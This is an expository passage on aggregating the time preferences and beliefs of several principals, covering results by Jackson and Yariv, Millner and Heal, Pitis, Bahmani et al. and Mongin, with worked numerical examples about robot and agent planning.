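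If a large population's discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of a reward t days away is 1/(1 + t) of its value today. This is *hyperbolic discounting*, which economists often use to model individuals who put off saving or exercise. A researcher who treats such a population as one average person could conclude that people are inconsistent even though each of them is consistent. Jackson and Yariv also suggest that a single person may be present-biased because they are balancing several motives, each of which is consistent on its own.

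Choosing a different discount factor for each date doesn't avoid present bias either. Suppose all members get the same utility from a moment's consumption, and the group adds up these utilities using any discount weight for each date. Jackson and Yariv prove that, under mild conditions, the group respects unanimity only if this total is equivalent to a weighted sum of the members' own values, with nonnegative weights. The group must then be present-biased or follow only members who share one discount factor.

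### Shared and private consumption

So far, the group has added up values. In their main theorem, Jackson and Yariv drop this assumption and allow any sufficiently smooth function that ranks streams of consumption for the group. There are no lotteries, so the result doesn't rely on Harsanyi's theorem. Everyone consumes the same stream, though they may enjoy it differently, and each person discounts at a constant rate. The theorem concerns functions with two properties:

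- **Unanimity.** This is weak Pareto with one addition: if everyone finds one stream at least as good as another, so does the group.
- **Stationarity.** At a single date, adding the same first step to two streams doesn't change how the group ranks them.

Jackson and Yariv call the second condition time consistency, and they also require that dates on which two streams are identical don't affect how the streams are ranked. A group that violates stationarity may never change its mind, because it could choose once and commit to that choice. But if the group ranks future streams the same way at every date (*time invariance*), violating stationarity does lead to reversals like the couple's.

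The theorem shows that the group's discount factor must equal that of one of its members. If no two members have the same discount factor, that member is a dictator. Like Pitis's contradiction, the dictatorship arises separately for each profile, and different profiles may have different dictators.

A compromise between the discount factors seems a natural way out, so it is worth seeing why it fails. Suppose Alice's factor is 0.9, Bob's is 0.5, and the group uses 0.7. They compare two streams of rewards over three steps:

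| Stream | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Value to Alice | Value to Bob | Value at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 200 | 200 | 200 | 542 | 350 | 438 |
| Dip | 247 | 60 | 300 | 544 | 352 | 436 |

Alice and Bob both prefer the stream with the dip, Bob because he likes getting more at the start and Alice because she doesn't mind waiting for the extra at the end. But the group, whose discount factor is between theirs, rejects it.

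Switching from level to dip changes the discounted total by 47 − 140γ + 100γ², where γ is the discount factor. This is a parabola, so it can be positive at 0.5 and 0.9 but negative at 0.7. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct a similar change whenever the group's factor lies between two members' factors without matching anybody's. If the group is more patient than every member, two steps are enough, because it will accept a delay that nobody wants. Two steps are also enough if it is less patient than every member, because it will refuse a delay that everybody wants.

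With only two time steps, the effect of a change on discounted utility is linear in γ, so it can't be positive at two discount factors and negative at one between them. If everyone gets the same utility from each moment's consumption, using an average discount factor therefore never contradicts a unanimous preference. The same is true over longer periods if each option is a single payment. A designer who tests a compromise only on choices like 10 now or 15 later will therefore never see it contradict a unanimous preference.

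Protecting whoever is worst off doesn't avoid the conflict either. Suppose Constantine and Patience maximise the lower of their two values. Rewards are never negative and Constantine discounts them more heavily, so his value is never higher than hers. Maximising the lower value therefore means maximising his, which makes him a hidden dictator.

One could correct for this by dividing each person's value by the value of receiving 1 every day forever, which is 2 for Constantine and 5 for Patience. The 10 today is then worth 5 to him and 2 to her, and the 15 tomorrow is worth 3.75 to him and 2.4 to her. The lower value is 2 for the 10 and 2.4 for the 15, so they wait. But if both options come two days later, the lower value is 1.25 for the 10 and 0.94 for the 15, so they no longer want to wait. This reversal is the opposite of present bias, and its direction depends on the choice of scale.

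Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, reached a similar conclusion for people who each have their own consumption stream. If a group respects the Pareto condition, ignores the past and is time-consistent, each person's utility must be additive and the group must maximise a weighted sum of these utilities. For the group's preferences to be stationary as well, everyone must have the same constant discount rate. Without stationarity, discount rates can differ and the group can still be time-consistent, with preferences that change with the date. Zuber considers even the other conditions unlikely to hold for real people.

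Unanimity is a stronger condition when consumption is private, because there are many more pairs of options on which everyone might agree. Jackson and Yariv's theorem is harder to prove because it uses only shared streams. They point out that a result like Zuber's follows from theirs, since a shared stream is a special case of private streams, but not the other way around.

### Voting over streams

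Majority voting avoids reversals over time. Adding the same first step to two streams doesn't change how anyone ranks them, so it doesn't change the votes. If Alice, Bob and Carla have discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, Alice and Carla vote to wait for 15 instead of taking 10, whether the choice is about today or next year. Carla, who has the median discount factor, seems to decide the outcome.

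She doesn't always. Add a third stream to the two from before:

| Stream | Rewards | Bob (0.5) | Carla (0.7) | Alice (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 200, 200, 200 | 350 | 438 | 542 |
| Dip | 247, 60, 300 | 352 | 436 | 544 |
| Shallow dip | 231, 120, 250 | 353.5 | 437.5 | 541.5 |

Bob and Alice prefer the dip to the level stream. Bob and Carla prefer the shallow dip to the dip. Carla and Alice prefer the level stream to the shallow dip. These majority preferences form a cycle, although all three people enjoy the same rewards and differ only in patience.

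This example follows one by Jackson and Yariv, who use discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1. They prove that majority voting leads to cycles whenever there are at least three people, everyone gets the same utility from a moment's consumption, no majority shares a discount factor, and the set of possible streams is rich enough. The published version, *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), extends the result to non-dictatorial voting methods in general.

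People with different discount factors weight the dates differently, and nobody's weights are a linear combination of the others'. With three people and three dates, we can therefore change the rewards to give each person any chosen gain or loss, as long as the rewards stay within the permitted range. This lets us reproduce the rankings in Condorcet's example, so majority rule can still produce a cycle even when everyone maximises a discounted sum of the same rewards.

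Restricting the streams can prevent cycles. The dip takes rewards from the middle and moves them both earlier and later, which is why the most and least patient people can agree against Carla. Jackson and Yariv show that a consistent ranking is possible if any two streams on the ballot differ only by moving consumption in one direction, either earlier or later. Votes on when to spend a single payment have this form, but votes on a whole budget over several years usually don't.

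The theorem doesn't measure how much the cycles matter. In the table, no one's values for the three streams differ by more than about 1 per cent, so no one loses much whichever stream is chosen. More extreme discount factors can make the differences larger.

### A laboratory test with planners

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, tested how people choose for others who differ in patience. According to their 2011 working paper, 60 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, each made 38 choices, each between two options that gave different payoffs to the three members of a group. The choices affected only others, because after every round the computer paired the participants at random and paid each one, in the role of one of the three members, according to the other's choice.

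The experimenters assigned discount factors to the members, because people's own patience is difficult to measure and might be inconsistent. Each stream of consumption was made up of blue, red and grey tokens, one colour for each date. A member with discount factor δ received 1 cent for a blue token, δ cents for a red one and δ² cents for a grey one. In the main sessions, planners saw only the resulting payoffs. In control sessions they saw the tokens and discount factors, and their choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in the main sessions.

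In one pair of questions, the options were 105 tokens at one date or 160 at the next, and the second question moved both options one date later. The first member had a discount factor of 0.2, the second had 0.9, and the third member's payoff was always 80.

| Question | Option | Payoffs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 105 at once | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| First | 160 one date later | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
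| Second | 105 after one date | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| Second | 160 after two dates | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

More than a third of the planners chose the earlier tokens in the first question and the later tokens in the second. Across all such questions, 75 per cent of planners were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or inconsistent in mixed ways. This distribution differed significantly from what random choices would have produced.

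The results of this experiment show how people weigh one person's money against another's. They are not evidence of impatience or weak self-control, because nobody had to wait for anything. A planner who always chose the larger sum would count as present-biased because of how the experimenters calculated the payoffs.

Most planners gave considerable weight to the sum of payoffs. Jackson and Yariv fitted a formula that scores each option by a times this sum minus (1 − a) times the payoffs' standard deviation, a measure of inequality. With the same a for all planners, the best fit was 0.75, which matched about 72 per cent of their choices. With a separate a for each planner, the formula matched 82 per cent. Roughly a third of planners acted as if they cared only about the sum, and the rest also disliked inequality to varying degrees. Planners seemed to care little about protecting the worst-off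 member. In two questions that differed mainly in which option was better for that member, only 4 per cent of planners answered them differently.

The weight on inequality, a, determines whether a planner reverses in the example. In the second question, waiting raises the sum by 20 and the standard deviation by roughly the same amount. A planner with a = 0.75 therefore waits in the second question but not in the first. If planners give more weight to inequality than to the sum, they take the earlier tokens both times and so appear consistent.

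## Keeping plans consistent by letting the weights change

Constantine and Patience went back on their plan because they added up their values with the same equal weights every day. They could have let the weights change instead. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that people who differ in patience can make a joint plan and keep to it, and that earlier work ruled this out only because it treated three different properties of preferences as one.

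### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Let c and c′ be two streams of future consumption, h the history so far, and a what happens in the next step. V_h is the group's value after history h, and V_ha is its value once a has happened as well. The properties are:

- **Time consistency.** V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) if and only if V_ha(c) ≥ V_ha(c′). The group ranks tomorrow's options today as it will rank them tomorrow.
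- **Stationarity.** V_h(a, c) ≥ V_h(a, c′) if and only if V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′). Putting the same step in front of both streams doesn't change how the group ranks them today.
- **Time invariance.** V_h(c) ≥ V_h(c′) if and only if V_ha(c) ≥ V_ha(c′). The group ranks streams that start today as it will rank the same streams tomorrow if they start then.

These formulas contain only three comparisons between c and c′, and each property makes two of them agree. If two properties hold, all three comparisons agree, so the remaining property holds too. No preference can therefore violate just one of them, and each of these examples violates two:

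| Example | Time consistency | Stationarity | Time invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine and Patience use equal weights every day | fails | fails | holds |
| Someone wants wine on day 10 and on no other day | holds | fails | fails |
| Bob's discount factor is 0.9 on Monday and 0.5 from Tuesday on | fails | holds | fails |

On any day, Constantine and Patience prefer 10 now to 15 a day later, so their preferences are time-invariant. But if both options are delayed by a day, they prefer the 15, then switch to the 10 when that day arrives.

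The wine example comes from *Time consistency and stationarity*. On day 0 this person wants wine in ten days but not in nine, which violates stationarity. On day 1 they want it in nine days but not in ten, which violates time invariance. Their preference about day 10 never changes, so their preferences are time-consistent.

On any one day, Bob applies the same discount factor to every delay, so his preferences that day are stationary. On Monday he plans to turn down 10 on Tuesday for 15 on Wednesday. By Tuesday his discount factor has fallen to 0.5, so the 15 is worth only 7.5 to him and he takes the 10.

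### What the theorem leaves open

Jackson and Yariv proved that a group that respects unanimity can't have stationary preferences if its members differ in patience, unless one of them dictates. A group that violates stationarity must also violate time consistency or time invariance. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance, so the group must be time inconsistent, and the published version of their theorem is subtitled "The Necessity of Time Inconsistency". Millner and Heal object that the paper touches on the assumption of time invariance only in a footnote. A group that gives up time invariance can still keep to its plans.

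They have a similar complaint about the laboratory experiment with planners. Each planner made one-off choices between fixed streams, so the results are strong evidence against stationarity but provide little evidence about time consistency. To test that, an experimenter would have to let the planner choose, deliver the first step of the chosen stream, and then ask again about what remains.

Experiments on individuals show that the distinction matters in practice. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, designed choices that distinguish all three properties. At least half of the participants were time-consistent, but only three quarters of those made stationary choices. Among the participants who changed their minds, about half had stationary preferences. A test of stationarity alone would therefore have misclassified a quarter of the time-consistent participants and about half of the inconsistent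 ones.

Millner and Heal also reinterpret a 2014 study of household spending by Adams and co-authors. The data clearly contradicted the idea that households use one discount factor and fixed weights. Weights that change over time at the rates derived below fitted the data much better. Adams and co-authors concluded that differences in patience make households inconsistent, but Millner and Heal read the same result as evidence that many households are consistent.

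### Weights that shrink at different rates

Suppose the group starts with weights w_A for Alice and w_B for Bob, and compares two plans that begin with the same step. The rewards for that step cancel. The rest of each plan counts for

w_A γ_A V_A(rest) + w_B γ_B V_B(rest)

After the step, the group will compare the same two remainders using the weights it has then. It will rank every pair of remainders as before only if the new weights are in the ratio w_A γ_A to w_B γ_B. So the group must multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. After τ steps, the weights are proportional to w_A γ_A^τ and w_B γ_B^τ.

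Millner and Heal prove that a group that adds up its members' values is time-consistent if and only if its weights follow this rule, and time-invariant if and only if its weights never change. It can be both only if everyone with a positive weight has the same discount factor.

With factors of 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob and equal weights at the start, the shares of the total weight are:

| Steps completed | Alice | Bob |
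|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 76% | 24% |
| 3 | 85% | 15% |
| 5 | 95% | 5% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

Under this rule, Constantine and Patience's weights after a day are 0.5 and 0.8. The 10 and the 15 then have the same totals as the day before, 13 and 13.35, so the pair waits for the 15 as planned.

Pitis reaches the same rule from the premises of his impossibility theorem. If the weights may depend on history, the two expansions in his proof agree when the new weights, w′_A and w′_B, are

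w′_A = w_A γ_A / γ_G and w′_B = w_B γ_B / γ_G

By his possibility theorem, if all the principals satisfy expected utility and time consistency, there are group preferences, one for each history, that meet all his axioms. The discount factors may depend on the state and the action, and then the weights depend on what the agent has done as well as how much time has passed.

In the work-and-play example, both objectives start with a weight of 1. After one day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 to the agent. Playing for one more day and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent starts work. The next day the weights are 0.25 and 0.81, so working has a larger advantage.

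The agent only needs to count days to know its weights, and doesn't have to remember that it played. Both discount factors are constant, so the weights on the second day are the same whatever it did on the first.

The theorem doesn't determine γ_G, the group's discount factor. If γ_G is 1, the weights after the first day are 0.5 and 0.9, and if it is 0.9, they are about 0.56 and 1. The ratio is the same, so the agent makes the same choices. The difference would matter only if the group had to compare its prospects after different histories, say a Monday in the kitchen and a Friday in the garage. An agent never has to make that comparison, because all its options at any point follow the same history. Pitis suggests setting γ_G to the highest individual factor or rescaling the weights to add up to 1 at every step, but he calls this a normative question and warns against accepting an answer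 just because it seems to work.

All of this applies to weighted sums. Hall and colleagues compare several other ways of combining people's values, and they list differences in time preference among the problems their framework leaves open.

### How much the agent has to remember

An agent could follow the rule by storing its whole history, but this quickly becomes impossible. With 20 states and 4 actions, each step is one of 80 state-action combinations, so ten steps can produce up to 80¹⁰ (about 10¹⁹) histories.

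Pitis shows that the group's reward becomes Markov again if the agent adds one number per objective to the state. Each number starts at 1, and at every step the agent multiplies it by γ_i/γ_G, where γ_i is that objective's discount factor. An objective's current weight is its number times its starting weight. With γ_G = 0.9, the number for work stays at 1, and the number for play falls to 0.56, then 0.31, then 0.17.

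The expanded state is short to write down, but the extra numbers can take infinitely many values, so standard planning methods for finite problems don't directly apply. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul et al., 2026) shows how to plan anyway when each principal's discount factor is constant and the goal is to maximize the sum of values measured from the start.

Their main example has two hotel owners, also called Alice and Bob, who each earn 3 million dollars a year. In any year they can expand the hotel. Each then loses 1 million that year instead of earning 3 million, and earns 6 million every year after that. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

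| Years before expanding | Alice | Bob | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

Alice would expand at once and Bob never would, but together they do best by waiting two years. Alice loses 0.67 and Bob gains 1.67 from the first year of waiting. With each further year, her loss shrinks to 2/3 of the previous one and his gain to 1/3. She loses 0.44 and he gains 0.56 from the second year, and she loses 0.30 and he gains only 0.19 from the third.

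A manager without memory can't wait exactly two years. The best such a manager can do is to choose at random each year. If p is the probability of staying small for another year, the values are

Alice: (11 − 8p)/(1 − 2p/3)  Bob: (2 + p)/(1 − p/3)

Bahmani and colleagues report a joint value of 13.67 for staying with probability 1/4. But the formulas give 13.25 for 1/4 and 13.67 for 3/4, where Alice gets 10 and Bob gets 3.67, so the paper seems to have swapped the probabilities of staying and expanding. The best probability of staying is about 0.81, which gives 13.68. Randomising gives a higher joint value than either deterministic policy without memory, but less than the 14.11 that a manager with a calendar can achieve.

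A calendar is all that any such agent needs. Bahmani and colleagues prove that some best policy is always a *counting strategy*, which chooses without randomness and depends only on the current state and the number of steps so far. Their algorithm finds one as follows:

1. It finds the policies that are best for the most patient principal. Among those it keeps the ones that are best for the next most patient, and so on. This gives the long-term policy, which for the hotel is to expand.
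2. For every other action, it calculates how much each principal would gain or lose by taking that action once and then returning to the long-term policy. If the agent takes the action one step later, each gain or loss shrinks by that principal's discount factor.
3. After some number of steps, no such detour has a positive total, because the gains of impatient principals have shrunk faster than the losses of patient ones. The algorithm works backwards from that point to find the best detours before it.

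In the hotel example, the long-term policy is worth 13. A detour that delays it by a year adds 1.00 at the start and 0.11 after one year, but subtracts 0.11 after two years. The agent therefore takes only the first two detours, which brings the total to 14.11.

The algorithm takes polynomial time if the discount factors are *reasonably spaced*, meaning roughly that any two are either equal or not extremely close. The designer can merge principals with equal factors by adding their rewards. But with factors of 100/199 and 101/201, which differ by about 0.000025, one of the examples takes 120,324 steps before the long-term policy is best. This matters only to someone who needs the exact optimum. When both factors are close to 0.5, rewards after even a hundred steps are worth almost nothing to either principal, so a designer can stop early with very little loss.

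Doing without memory doesn't make planning easier. Bahmani and colleagues show that deciding whether a memoryless policy can reach a given joint value is NP-hard, even with two principals who always receive identical rewards. They prove this by turning a logic puzzle into an MDP. The puzzle is to decide whether each variable can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list, such as "x or not-y or z", is true.

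In this MDP, the agent arrives at a state for x or not-x and picks a "true" or a "false" ending. The true ending gives both principals a reward of −1, then 1 at every later step. The false ending gives them 1, then −1 at every later step. The principals' discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4. The false ending has a slightly higher joint value if the agent arrives after two steps, through a variable, and the true ending does if it arrives after three steps, through a clause. An agent with a clock can choose between them by checking how many steps it took. A memoryless agent has to pick one ending for each state, so it reaches the highest value only if each variable leads to at least one state with the false ending and each clause leads to at least one with the true ending. Finding endings that meet these conditions is equivalent to solving the puzzle.

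In tests on randomly generated problems, the full algorithm's running time grew linearly with the number of states, up to 2,000, and remained manageable with 101 principals. As the ratio of two discount factors rose from 1.32 to about 4, the time fell from about 0.3 seconds to under 0.02. Some tests had up to 100,000 states with six principals, but the times that Bahmani and colleagues highlight for these leave out the first stage, which took the longest. Tests on random problems also provide little evidence of how long the detours last in real ones.

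### The first day's weights rule for ever

A group that follows the rule derives the weights for all its later decisions from those it had on its first day. As a result, it may give up a large gain for one member to provide a small gain for another. For example, if Alice and Bob have discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and start with equal weights, Alice's weight at step 10 is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, times Bob's. If the robot can then give either 1 to Alice or 300 to Bob, it gives 1 to Alice.

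At the start, this made sense to both of them. A reward of 300 ten steps away was worth 0.29 to Bob, and a reward of 1 at the same distance was worth 0.35 to Alice. But at step 10, Bob values an immediate reward as much as he did at the start. If the robot had little to offer him in the early steps, he has lost his influence and received little in return.

*Collective intertemporal choice*, an earlier working paper by Millner and Heal (2015), works out what the rule does to a shared resource when each person's utility is the logarithm of their consumption. The most patient person's share grows towards 100 per cent, and the discount rate that the group applies to its total consumption falls steadily towards that person's rate.

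Millner and Heal defend the rule with the example of twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient. A planner gives each of them half. When the planner returns ten years later, Ada has spent much more of her half than Bertha has. If the planner's preferences are time-invariant, only the future counts, and the twins' claims on it are still equal. So the planner takes some of Bertha's savings and gives them to Ada.

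For example, suppose each twin starts with 100, and every year Ada spends 10 per cent of what she has left and Bertha spends 2 per cent. After ten years Ada has 34.9 and Bertha has 81.7. Splitting the total equally gives each of them 58.3, so Bertha loses 23.4 because she saved more. A time-consistent planner would let each twin keep what she has, and Millner and Heal expect most people to agree.

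They also interpret the rule a second way. Suppose the group's weights never change, but it counts everyone's utility from the first day onward. The past is fixed, so it can't affect the ranking of future plans. That leaves each person's future value multiplied by γ^τ, which is the same as letting the weights shrink. On this reading, the planner compares the twins' lives since the inheritance.

The example supports the rule less than it seems to. Ada's weight falls as time passes, no matter how much she has consumed. If a thief had taken her half in the first year, a planner dividing what was left would still use the reduced weight. Readers who side with Bertha probably do so because Ada has already enjoyed her money, which a sum of utilities doesn't reflect. The twins' 60th birthday is also special because someone chose an equal split on that day, and a designer needs some reason to treat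 the day the robot was switched on as equally special.

The case for the rule is even weaker if the people change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that discovers enough oil to last for generations. Some citizens want to extract it quickly and others want to save it, and each generation decides by weighing the opinions of its own members. They find time invariance the more plausible description of this case, since people who are dead or not yet alive have no vote. They don't claim that a country ought to decide this way, but Pitis objects to the alternative, arguing that the current generation shouldn't have to carry out its ancestors' preferences.

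People with a constant discount factor satisfy both time consistency and time invariance, so observing their choices can't settle which of the two the group should keep.

### Discounting the past

Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the agent commits to a plan for N steps and then resets all weights to their starting values. The first decision maker loses little, because distant steps are worth little on the first day. In the work-and-play example, playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth 3.09, whatever happens afterwards, while always working is worth 3.00. But the agent plays again after every reset.

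*Historical discounting* lets old weights fade gradually. At each step, the agent calculates the weight that the consistent rule would give, then mixes it with the weight the objective would have if the agent were starting fresh:

new weight = η × (old weight × γ_i/γ_G) + (1 − η) × fresh weight

If η is 1, this is the consistent rule. If it is 0, the agent starts afresh at every step.

In Pitis's numerical example, the agent's taste for play changes. Over the first ten days, the weight on play shifts steadily to a new objective, which rewards play only if the agent hasn't played in the previous nine days, and which has a discount factor of 0.9. Work keeps a weight of 1 throughout. The last column gives the value of the resulting behaviour by the first day's weights:

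| η | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.3 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Plays once, works for 23 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
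| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

Setting η to 0.98 lowers the plan's value on the first day by only 0.002, and the agent still ends up playing every ten days, in line with its later preferences. But the table values every plan from the first day. By the weights of day 10, when the change of taste is complete, the best plan is to play at once and then every ten days, which is worth 3.31. With η at 0.98, the agent works until day 51, and its plan is worth only 3.00 by those weights. With η at 0.9, its plan is worth 3.18. Moving from 0.98 to 0.9 therefore lowers the plan's value by about 0.09 on the first day's weights and raises it by about 0.18 on day 10's. Whoever sets η has to decide how to trade one day's valuation against another's.

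The group's discount factor, γ_G, also matters here, although it made no difference under the consistent rule. Mixing adds an old weight to a new one, so the result depends on their relative scale. In the original example, where tastes don't change, if γ_G is 0.9, the agent starts work on the second day only if η is above 0.9. If the designer instead rescales the inherited weights to a constant total at every step, η only has to be above 0.875. Pitis suggests both ways of setting γ_G, and with η at 0.89, the agent would play on the second day under the first and work under the second.

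### Successive planners as players in a game

A group can also keep its weights fixed and accept that it will rank plans differently later. Economists then treat the planner at each date as a separate player who controls only that date's action and foresees what later players will do. In a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, no player could do better by acting differently, whatever has happened before.

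This doesn't necessarily help the procrastinator. If the game has a last day, the agent plays on that day because 0.5 is more than 0.3. The agent on the day before can't influence that choice, so it plays too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier day. The agent therefore plays every day, which is the outcome it wanted to avoid.

If the game never ends, there are other equilibria. For example, every player could follow the plan of playing once and then always working, with any lapse leading to play forever. A player who lapses then gets 1.00 instead of 3.00, so nobody does. The threat is technically credible, because playing is the best response when everyone else is going to play. But the day after a lapse, the agent would do better to forgive itself and go back to work, and a player who expects forgiveness has no reason to resist playing.

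Millner and Heal exclude such threats by taking the limit of finite games as their last day moves further into the future. Their planner manages a shared resource for people with logarithmic utility. She would like to give patient people a growing share, but she knows that each later planner will return to the original weights. Each person therefore gets a constant share of consumption, which is inefficient by every planner's standards.

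In one example, three people have discount rates of 1, 1.5 and 3 per cent, with weights proportional to those rates. The formulas imply that the planners consume 1.83 per cent of the remaining resource each year and give 55 per cent of that to the least patient person. If they could all commit to the best rule with constant shares, they would consume 1.5 per cent a year and divide it equally. Every planner would prefer this to the equilibrium, but each would gain by breaking the commitment while the others kept it.

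If planners of this kind divide the resource among its users in suitable shares and never interfere again, the result is better at every date than what they would choose if they kept control.

For a public good that nobody can divide, such as clean air, Millner and Heal consider letting people vote in each period on how much to consume. The majority cycles that Jackson and Yariv found among whole streams don't arise, because each vote concerns only one number and the voters foresee the later votes. The person with the median discount rate decides, and a majority always prefers the result to the planners' equilibrium. Voting doesn't always produce higher total welfare than that equilibrium, but it does when Millner and Heal use discount rates that economists recommended in a survey and weights that compensate impatient people. In that case, the planners' equilibrium falls short of the best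 committed rule by about twice as much as voting does.

In general MDPs, equilibria of this kind exist but can be hard to find. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) proves that an equilibrium policy exists for an agent whose discounting changes over time, but notes that it isn't always clear that the agent should follow it. In *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) study a version in which each time step has its own discount factor. Computing an exact equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the time needed grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case, so they also give an algorithm for finding an approximate one.

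Researchers still use this approach for groups. In *Equilibrium singular dividend control under ambiguity aggregation of heterogeneous discount rates*, Cao, Guan and colleagues (2026) apply it to a firm that pays dividends to shareholders who differ in patience. They justify it with the claim that such groups are generally inconsistent, for which they cite Jackson and Yariv as well as Millner and Heal (2018). But the latter paper is the published version of the argument above, in which Millner and Heal set out to refute that claim.

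Cao and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which the firm pays out any cash above a fixed level. If the planner averages the shareholders' values, exactly one such equilibrium exists, and the level is higher when more shareholders are patient. The planner may instead give more weight to shareholders whose values are low, for instance by averaging the logarithms of the values. In that case no such equilibrium exists, because each payment changes the shareholders' values and therefore the weight the planner gives to each discount rate.

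## Principals who hold different beliefs

So far, Alice and Bob have differed in what they want and how patient they are, but have agreed on the likely results of the robot's actions. Now suppose Alice thinks the washing machine leaks during a load of laundry with probability 0.05, and Bob thinks the probability is 0.20.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover principals who hold different beliefs. Its proof uses lotteries that have the same expected value for each principal, and the group must calculate those values with the same probabilities as the principals. If a lottery depends on whether the machine leaks, Alice and Bob assign different probabilities to the leak, and it isn't clear whose the group should use.

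### Combining beliefs and tastes separately

The obvious remedy is to combine the two kinds of disagreement separately, for instance by averaging the probabilities and adding the utilities. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, studied all procedures of this kind. They assumed:

- The group's probabilities depend only on the principals' probabilities, and its utilities depend only on their utilities.
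- If all principals hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them.
- The group's choices are always Pareto-efficient.

They proved that the group must then take its probabilities from a dictator.

A simple bet shows why the group can't compromise between different beliefs. Suppose only Alice cares whether the robot plays jazz in the evening, and only Bob cares whether it bakes a dessert. The robot could play jazz if the washing machine leaks that afternoon, or it could play jazz with probability 0.05, using a random draw whose odds everybody accepts. Alice is indifferent between these plans because she thinks a leak has probability 0.05, and Bob is indifferent because he doesn't care about jazz. By Pareto indifference, the group must be indifferent too. Unless it gives no weight to Alice's enjoyment, it must therefore also believe that a leak has probability 0.05.

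The same argument, with dessert instead of jazz and a draw with probability 0.20, shows that the group must believe the probability is 0.20 unless it ignores Bob. It can't hold both beliefs, so it has to ignore one of the two people. Averaging the beliefs to 0.125 would contradict both people's indifference.

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved a similar result for a single, fixed profile of preferences, so giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't help. For two people who differ in both beliefs and tastes, Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, lists what each version of the Pareto condition leaves open to a group that maximises expected utility:

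| Condition | What the group can do |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Copy one person's beliefs and utilities, or copy the beliefs and reverse the utilities |
| Weak Pareto | Copy one person's beliefs and utilities |
| Strong Pareto | Nothing |

Copying Alice's preferences alone fails strong Pareto, as before, because it ignores Bob's preferences when Alice is indifferent. Letting Bob break her ties would fix this but violate the continuity axiom.

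In larger groups, the full result requires that nobody's beliefs or utilities are a combination of other people's. Otherwise there can be exceptions. Suppose Carla has Alice's tastes but thinks the machine leaks with probability 0.35. The average of her belief and Alice's is 0.20, which is what Bob believes. If the group uses 0.20 as its probability, gives Alice and Carla equal weights and gives Bob any positive weight, it will satisfy even strong Pareto.

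Mongin's proof also suggests that the group can avoid the conflict by using one utility function after a leak and another after a dry load. Pareto indifference still makes the group's value a weighted sum of the principals' values, as long as each value is calculated with that person's own beliefs. With equal weights, the sum multiplies Alice's utility by 0.05 and Bob's by 0.20 after a leak, and by 0.95 and 0.80 after a dry load. Because these ratios differ, no single utility function for the group fits both cases.

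Mongin considers this too easy, because if utilities can vary freely with the state of the world, we can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices. Doubling its utilities in one state and halving that state's probability, for example, leaves all its choices unchanged. He therefore also tests a stricter theory, which identifies people's beliefs partly from what they would choose if they held a given set of probabilities. Under that theory the impossibility returns, though only for states in which people's utilities differ enough. A group whose utilities depend on the state can thus respect unanimity, but it may no longer have anything we could call its own beliefs.

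### A bet about a cake

Critch and Russell accept that the group's utilities will depend on what the robot observes, and work out how. In their example, a robot will see a cake and then give all of it to Alice, all to Bob, or half to each. Each person gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that it will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green.

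If the robot always shares the cake, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both therefore prefer this policy to sharing before the robot sees the cake. The policy works like a bet on trivia, where who gets the money depends on a fact that neither person needs to know.

The robot can't produce this policy by applying a fixed weighting after it sees the cake. Let r be Alice's weight and 1 − r Bob's. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, sharing scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). Alice gets everything if r is above 2/3, Bob gets everything if r is below 1/3, and they share if r is in between. None of these scores depends on the cake's colour, so the robot divides a red cake the same way as a green one.

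The robot could let the colour decide only at a tie. If r is exactly 2/3, giving Alice the whole cake and sharing it both score 20, so the robot could give her all of a red cake and half of a green one. That policy is worth 29 to Alice but only 0.9 × 20 = 18 to Bob, because he never gets more than half. If r is 1/3, Alice is the one who never gets more than half. Every fixed weighting therefore gives at least one of them less than the 27 that both expect from the bet.

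### Weights that follow predictions

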